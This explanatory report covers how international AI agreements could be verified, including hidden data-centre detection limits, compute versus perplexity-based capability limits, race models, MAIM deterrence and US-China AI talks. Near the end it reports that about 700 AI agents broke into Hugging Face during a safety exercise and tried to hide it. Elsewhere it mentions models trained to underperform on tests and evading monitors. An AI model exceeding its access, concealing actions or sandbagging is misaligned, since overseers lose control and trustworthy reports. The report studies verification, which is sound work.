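Koopmanschap and Barten explain that smaller data centres are harder to recognise from their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 10 MW and probably has large cooling towers, although it could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

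Satellites may fail to detect sites below about 10 MW, their limit for reliable detection. The limit comes from one study of an automatic classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and an intelligence agency with better images might detect sites below 10 MW reliably. The study also didn't test sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

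Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also use that much. Scher and Thiergart add that satellite pictures are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

Whether a limit of 10,000 H100e is good enough depends on the amount of computation in the agreement and how long a violator is willing to wait:

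| Size of training run (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 80,000 |

A hidden site could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days and still be too small for satellites to find reliably. A run of 10²⁶ operations would require either a site well above the size that satellites can reliably find or much more time. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four would ban training above a set number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

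The verifier can improve its chances by combining methods. Suppose satellites have a 50 percent chance of finding a particular hidden site, electricity records 40 percent and whistleblowers 30 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79 percent.

They probably aren't independent, because an owner who takes trouble to hide a building will probably also disguise its power supply and choose its staff carefully. Imagine that half of violators are careless and half are careful:

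| | Satellites | Electricity records | Whistleblowers | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless violator | 90% | 70% | 55% | 99% |
| Careful violator | 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 61% |

Each method is as good on average as before, but the combined chance falls from 79 to 61 percent. The figure for the careful violator matters most, because a government that breaks a treaty with its main rival will presumably be careful. If all three methods always failed together, combining them would be no better than using satellites alone, at 50 percent. Adding a method therefore helps most when it relies on evidence that a violator can't hide in the same way. A record of missing chips is a good example, since it exists before anyone has built the site.

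### Four reports on what is possible

Four of these reports assess whether the whole system could work, and at first sight they contradict each other.

| Report | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues (July 2025) | Developers can train across many small sites, algorithms may improve quickly, and the rules also cover secret military and intelligence work | No one can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but it should be possible after five years of serious effort |
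| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) | The rules cover only work that takes thousands of chips several months | States could build six largely separate layers of checks, but violators could get round the technical ones until research improves them |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) | Governments accept inspectors beside the chips and restrictions on research | The agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now |
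| Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) | States carry out the technical measures in full, with no legal, commercial or political obstacles | Monitoring known chips stays manageable as the limit falls, but finding hidden ones doesn't |

The biggest disagreement is between the first report, which concludes that such rules can't be verified today, and the third, which maintains that its treaty would work now. They differ mainly in how much intrusion they assume governments will accept. Harack and colleagues want to check the work of armies and intelligence agencies without exposing their secrets, which requires new equipment and a jointly secured data centre. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They would accept permanent on-site inspectors and switch off chips that no one can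 check.

MIRI's treaty is also much stricter than a duty to declare. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and forbid anyone to keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so the limit on chips supports the limit on training. But verifiers would have to find clusters that cost about $500,000 and are far too small for a satellite to recognise. MIRI relies on supply records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find them.

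Koopmanschap and Barten's more hopeful findings also depend on drastic measures. They consider known chips controllable because the authorities can shut down the data centre as a last resort, and new chips controllable because the authorities can stop production. Both measures are technically possible, but neither is available under an agreement that only requires declarations.

All four reports expect hardware to be the main thing to monitor, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage worked on both of the July 2025 reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the Oxford report and MIRI's treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten took their three-part division of the problem from MIRI. Ansari, who reviewed much of the same literature from an engineering point of view, is less optimistic and concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed.

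### Limiting computation or capability

A fixed computation threshold becomes a worse guide to what a model can do over time. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, and the agreement would have to cover runs of that size. A hidden site could then finish the training in 90 days with 13 H100s, compared with 3,200 today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the computation needed by a factor of seven.

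Developers can also make a model more capable without another large training run. Ansari lists several ways, including training an existing model further, which usually takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, and distilling a stronger one. A declaration rule therefore has to specify whether the computation used to train the first model counts towards the second. If it doesn't, a developer could declare very little computation and still obtain a strong model.

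Running a model also takes computation, and a model often does better with more time to work on an answer. An agreement that covers only training wouldn't reveal that a rival had begun running a million copies of a model it trained last year. MIRI proposes stopping training before a dangerous model exists, because controlling how such a model is used would require more invasive checks. It may already be too late to do this for some uses, such as hacking. Daley treats training compute as a useful early sign for the near future and expects negotiators will have to revise what they monitor.

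The alternative is to limit capability directly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would pass each limit only after showing that it has adequate safeguards, and for the first limit it would have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman also disclose that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, a pause its competitors couldn't have checked, and that it did so without knowing whether they had comparable standards.

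Altman and Brockman want to use *perplexity*, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each fragment, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and then calculates

log-perplexity = − average of log p.

A lower score means better predictions. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published scores for the company's own models on company code kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that could regularly solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

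One clear advantage of perplexity over a limit on computation is that it accounts for better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to make the same predictions with a third of the computation, the model still gets the same score.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he welcomed the disclosure but thought the measure inadequate, because it covers only the first stage of training. Later, reward-based training can greatly improve a model's ability without changing its perplexity. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

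| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to do more reward-based training, which the measure doesn't cover. He would rather combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

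Others doubt that companies could compare their scores at all. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score depends on the data and on how each company splits text into fragments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same objection from Microsoft's AI chief, and says that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. Two governments could partly solve the comparison problem by agreeing on a secret test text and a standard way of scoring it, but this would not solve Kaplan's main problem.

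A limit on training computation that is high enough to verify easily may be too high to cover the models that matter. According to Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. An agreement that covered only runs above 10²⁶ would have missed most of a leading company's models that year. A lower limit would be harder to verify, because a hidden site that could do a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days is too small for satellites to find reliably.

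Verifying a capability limit still requires monitoring chips. A verifier who tests a model has to know that the developer has no better one, including on other machines, and hasn't trained this one to do badly on purpose. The test also comes after much of the training is over. The two approaches therefore work better together. A declaration based on computation gives early notice, and the verifier then tests the model at agreed points during training. Daley similarly argues that a system which detects a prohibited run only after someone has copied the finished model gives no warning.

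### Better monitoring also exposes more

Fear of revealing secrets has often prevented arms control, and Daley argues that better monitoring of AI could make the problem worse. Software that can find a prohibited training run in a mass of records can also infer other secrets from them. A series of simple totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, the same data might indicate when the next model is due. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records in five years, with better software.

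Daley thinks this can set off a cycle. A government that fears exposure provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which worries the first government more. Opponents can usually find a technical reason for their demands. During the test-ban talks, critics pointed out that a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by detonating it in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it.

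Engineers have tried to break the cycle by letting a verifier get an answer without seeing the evidence behind it. Hashes let a developer commit to its records without showing them. Harack and colleagues propose that the two countries then build a data centre on neutral ground and guard it together. The developer's data and the verifier's tests would go in encrypted, and only the results would come out. If each result were just a pass or a fail, 10,000 tests would release 1,250 bytes, far too little to steal a model, whose weights can take up 200 gigabytes.

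This largely addresses the fear of theft, provided the building is as secure as its designers hope. It does less about Daley's concern, because the agreement requires each side to declare the existence, date and size of its training runs, and these facts are themselves revealing. The parties could make the declarations vaguer by giving a range of sizes or a month instead of a day, but they would get less warning. Daley also wants limits on how long the verifier keeps data, and a way for the inspected country to see what the verifier collected. He mentions research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that it doesn't show the approach would work against a hostile state.

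The cycle is a prediction, and the X-ray machine at Votkinsk is a precedent against it. But inspectors used that machine to answer one question about one object, and a continuous record of a data centre's power use or network traffic is much harder to confine to one question.

Daley's main practical suggestion is for the two countries to test the equipment together before they negotiate, measuring what it detects and what information it leaks. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban through the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades on methods that the 1996 treaty adopted. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so he proposes short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially, with laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies taking part.

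## Acting on an uncertain estimate

A government usually has to decide what to do about a rival before it knows how far along the rival is. Without an agreement, it has no declarations or inspectors to rely on, and if it waits for clear evidence, the rival may finish first. A poor estimate can still support a good decision if the government separates how likely the feared development is from how sure it must be before taking a particular step.

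### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival's AI laboratory is within months of a breakthrough. They then see a warning sign, such as a leading research team that suddenly stops publishing. They believe the sign appears in 80 percent of cases where a breakthrough is near and in 10 percent of cases where it isn't. The sign should raise their estimate to about 30 percent, not to the 80 percent they might assume.

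To see why, imagine 1,000 such situations. A breakthrough is near in 50 of them, and the sign appears in 40 of those. In the other 950 no breakthrough is near, but the sign still appears in 95. The probability that a sign is a real warning is therefore

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent.

The sign is good evidence because it multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by eight. But breakthroughs were so unlikely to begin with that false alarms still outnumber real ones by more than two to one. If the analysts look for the sign and don't find it, the probability of a breakthrough falls to about 1 percent.

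All three starting figures are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on two of them:

| Change to one figure | Probability after seeing the sign |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Starting probability is 1% | 7% |
| Starting probability is 20% | 67% |
| Sign appears in 60% of real cases | 24% |
| Sign appears in 5% of harmless cases | 46% |
| Sign appears in 20% of harmless cases | 17% |

Analysts are most likely to neglect how often a warning sign appears in harmless cases. They remember the laboratory that went quiet before a big result, but to estimate that rate, they would also have to count the laboratories that went quiet because somebody left or a project failed.

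A second sign of the same quality would raise the probability from 30 to 77 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Two reports from the same leak count as one sign. A rival may also learn which signs analysts watch for and suppress or stage them. Such a sign then becomes less common in real cases or more common in harmless ones, so it loses much of its value.

### How sure a government has to be

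Let *C* be what a response costs if the alarm is false, and *B* the loss it prevents, after its own costs, if the alarm is real. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, responding is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (B + C).

The costs of a false alarm and a missed detection therefore set the threshold, and each possible response has its own. Here are three, with invented costs:

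| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Speed up the government's own research | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Sabotage the rival's data centres | 300 | 60 | 83% |

At 30 percent, the government should collect more intelligence and perhaps speed up its research, but it shouldn't attack the rival. On these figures, even two independent signs wouldn't justify sabotage. Arguing over whether 30 percent is "high" is pointless until someone specifies what action the government is considering.

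A low threshold suited the American air force's search for Soviet nuclear debris in 1949, because each of its many false alerts required only some extra flights and laboratory work. Estimators during the missile gap used a similarly low threshold for a much more expensive decision. They treated an overestimate as extra insurance, which amounted to setting *C* close to zero, and with *C* that low almost any alarm justifies a response.

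After one sign, a government could also wait and look for a second, independent one. The second sign has a 31 percent chance of appearing, which would raise the probability from 30 percent to 77 percent. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 9 percent. Either result is far easier to act on than 30 percent, so the second look is worthwhile unless the rival could finish in the meantime.

The same reasoning applies to slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that bigger was always better. Suppose the lead is estimated at about six months, with a 90 percent range of three to nine. If the rival kept up its pace,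 a six-month pause would carry an even chance of losing the lead, and a three-month pause about a 5 percent chance. Officials could choose between those risks only if some lead would satisfy them. Qian thinks that usually none would, because people afraid of losing seize on whatever evidence confirms their fear.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

Better intelligence lets a government set its response more accurately. But using simple mathematical models, economists and political scientists have found that everyone is safer with rivals knowing exactly where they stand relative to each other only if certain conditions hold.

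The best-known model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016). *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended it. In the extended version, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − *η*, where *η* is the *enmity* between the two.

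Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the better performer always wins. Suppose both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the other state gets (1 − *η*)*s*. The laggard gains nothing by cutting its own safety below that level, because a victory that risky would be worth less to it than losing. The leader therefore only has to stay ahead of a laggard with safety (1 − *η*)*s*, and the most safety it can afford is

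s = Δ ÷ η, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity of 0.9, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 or more takes no risk. It accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster if it is ahead by 0.45, and a 90 percent chance if it is ahead by 0.09. A leader that knows accurately how far ahead it is will therefore feel safe with a large lead and act recklessly with a very small one.

If each state knows only its own capability, it chooses safety of *x* ÷ (1 + *η*). Now the weak states take the biggest risks, since they can't see whether the race is already lost. And if a state doesn't know even its own capability, it has little idea whether cutting corners would help, and it is more careful. With enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

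| Range of capability (μ) | States know neither capability | States know only their own | States know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When capabilities vary widely, learning about the rival roughly doubles the danger, because some races still turn out to be close and both sides then know it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their model, the chance that a state with performance *k₁* beats one with performance *k₂* is

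1 ÷ (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If a state gives up a tenth of the maximum safety to gain 0.1 in performance against an equal rival, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 percent when *m* is 1, to 65 percent when *m* is 6, and to 88 percent when *m* is 20. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state very little. A close race is then less frightening, and the main remaining danger is a weak state that gambles because it doesn't know how far behind it is. Telling it the truth helps. For the values the researchers plotted, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

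In these models, knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer if success depends heavily on luck, or if one side is likely to turn out far ahead. It makes the race more dangerous if small leads decide the winner and the two sides are close. Enmity makes every version of the race more dangerous. So does the possibility that the loser's unsafe tests, as well as the winner's, could cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

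Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of this. The United States learned from Sputnik that it was in a close race, and President Eisenhower pushed a delayed satellite project forward. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing results on nuclear fission while a bomb was a remote prospect, and the Americans began to hide theirs around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable.

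These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it and other explanations are possible. South Africa, for example, had few rivals in a position to race. The paper cites the American missile build-up as a case of a state gambling because it thought it was behind, but building more missiles than necessary is different from cutting corners on safety.

The model also leaves out the most common error in this history, having a detailed but wrong estimate, as American leaders did in 1959. Its states either know a rival's capability exactly or know only the odds. They cannot spy, bluff, negotiate or attack each other, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list several of these as future work.

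It is hard to say how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Several companies have repeatedly reached similar results within months of each other, which suggests that it wouldn't be very decisive. That would change if AI systems began to improve their successors so quickly that rivals could never catch up. What states believe about this matters as much as the truth, because in the model a state cuts corners when it expects a small lead to be decisive. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype could raise the risk this way, and gave excitement about the imminent arrival of human-level AI as an example. Progress since then has dated the example, but the warning still applies to claims that the first to finish will win everything.

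### Deterrence by sabotage

One well-known proposal that starts from that claim is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, could dominate all others. They reason that no major power would let a rival get there first, so any state that made an aggressive bid for superintelligence could expect the others to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) and think the fear of it would stop states from trying.

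The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. That required each side to recognise an attack and to know that the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, an observer has the much harder task of judging how close a rival is to something nobody has ever built. A false alarm could start a war, while a missed detection would, on the proposal's assumptions, give the rival lasting dominance. Earlier work by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, suggests that such judgments drive decisions to attack. In their model, the estimated time a rival needs to finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than whether the rival is building one.

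One of Jason Ross Arnold's four objections in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that chips, computing power and data centres, the things a rival can observe most easily, are poor proxies for progress. A new algorithm or more efficient learning from data could matter just as much, as DeepSeek-R1 suggested. Washington might see China stockpiling chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. The deterrence proposal he criticises does call for ways to tell destabilising projects from ordinary use, and it lists AI scientists' professional activities as something else to watch. Arnold doubts that either government could make the distinction accurately and in time. Satellites wouldn't help much, since they can't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

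Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts that are too quick to follow. MAIM works only if there is an interval when a project is visibly dangerous and still unfinished. In what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days, and no government could detect that, decide what to do and respond in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the possibility seriously and rely on what they see as the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's project. But if the final stage is that short, a government would have to strike before that stage begins, when the evidence is weaker, and so take the most drastic response available on an estimate like the 30 percent in the earlier example.

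The objection about dispersed development seems less serious, at least for now, because a very large training run still takes tens of thousands of chips, which few organisations have. When Arnold wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing leading models, some at several sites, and a rival would have had to watch them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs fewer computers in one place, but Arnold answers that these tools don't exist and may arrive too late. Dispersal does make the two sides' positions unequal. Arnold thinks American laboratories are much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, so Beijing might see more than Washington and be less prone to false alarms.

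Observing a laboratory closely usually means spying on it, which could itself escalate the conflict. A spy who can report on a model may also be able to steal it, and the victim can't know which the spy intends. A state that feared sabotage would have good reason to understate its progress, unlike Khrushchev, who boasted about his missiles. Rivals would learn to distrust claims of slow progress, and a laboratory that was behind would have no easy way to prove it.

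RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticise the proposal more broadly in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), and question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, with good reason. Nuclear deterrence threatened a response to an attack that both sides would have recognised as one, whereas MAIM threatens an attack in response to research, much of it legal, commercial and ambiguous. The target may well have nuclear weapons, so its leaders might not believe the threat. If they did, they would have a reason to strike first, before the rival decided that their project was too advanced. AI Frontiers describes the same spiral.

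Small error rates also add up. Suppose each of two states has a 1 percent chance a year of attacking because of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could fairly answer that they are describing a danger as well as recommending a policy. They think MAIM would arise from the race whether or not anyone endorsed it, and that governments should therefore make it more stable by talking to each other and building data centres away from cities. Arnold accepts MAIM as a starting point and wants governments to track more indicators and agree on clear thresholds for action. These thresholds would reduce accidental attacks, but a rival would also learn from them how far it could safely go.

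MAIM also assumes that the major powers all believe superintelligence is coming and would be decisive. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Chinese AI companies seem to be starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond it. If China's leaders think the same way, they have less reason to threaten American data centres, and they may not realise what Washington would regard as a provocation.

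### Notification and confidence-building

Governments can also reduce false alarms without threatening anyone. *Confidence-building measures* are voluntary steps that make a rival's behaviour clearer and let both sides talk quickly, without limiting what either may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1988 they agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

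Such notice makes warning signs more useful. In the earlier example, the alarming sign appeared in 10 percent of harmless cases. If a rival explained most of these in advance, leaving the sign unexplained in only 2 percent of harmless cases, there would be a fifth as many false alarms. An unexplained sign would then raise the probability of a breakthrough from 5 percent to 68 percent, instead of to 30 percent. This works only if the notices are honest and reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never got to the Russian radar crews, and their alarm reached President Yeltsin.

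China and the United States already have measures of this kind for their armed forces. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that in November the two militaries reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington at the start of that month.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

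The AI talks between the United States and China began within their trade negotiations. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a way for the countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at that month's trade talks the countries' first dialogue on AI.

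After Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same two purposes. Trump had played down the prospect of anything more before the summit, writing that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports.

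The agreement has no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as confidence-building rather than arms control because it would not restrain AI development or change the balance between the two countries. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

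The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but a Caixin article five days later still described the next dialogue as due that month, and Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. United Daily News also described the deadline as the end of the fourth quarter, so a December session might still be on time.

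The leaders' own meeting produced two statements, both from the American side. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in none of the written statements from the meeting.

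### Whether talking changes much

An incident channel could prevent some dangerous misunderstandings. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If agents like these had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger for a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

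Regular meetings might help too, since officials who already know each other can probably sort out an ambiguous event faster. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for making a habit of talking before it is needed. Both sides also show signs of seeing a common danger. Four days before Trump's announcement, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that rapidly improving AI could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cautions that this may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

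Sceptics start by questioning how much one government can learn from the other's message. Suppose Beijing thinks a break-in is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. After a real accident, Washington would report one 90 percent of the time, but after a deliberate attack it might also claim an accident 60 percent of the time. Its message then raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. If Washington also sent technical records that it could fake after only one in ten attacks, the probability would rise to 90 percent. The channel would therefore be much more useful if the two countries agreed in advance what evidence to send, but such records could reveal how a company's models and defences work. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

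Triolo says both governments would also need incident reports from their own companies, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A low threshold would produce many trivial notices, and a high one might exclude the early, ambiguous events that cause the most confusion.

The channel would also do little to show how far ahead either country is, because a laboratory that makes a breakthrough without an accident has no incident to report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might be about as much as the relationship can bear, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks could help each government understand the risks. The competition has continued during the talks. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce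 Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
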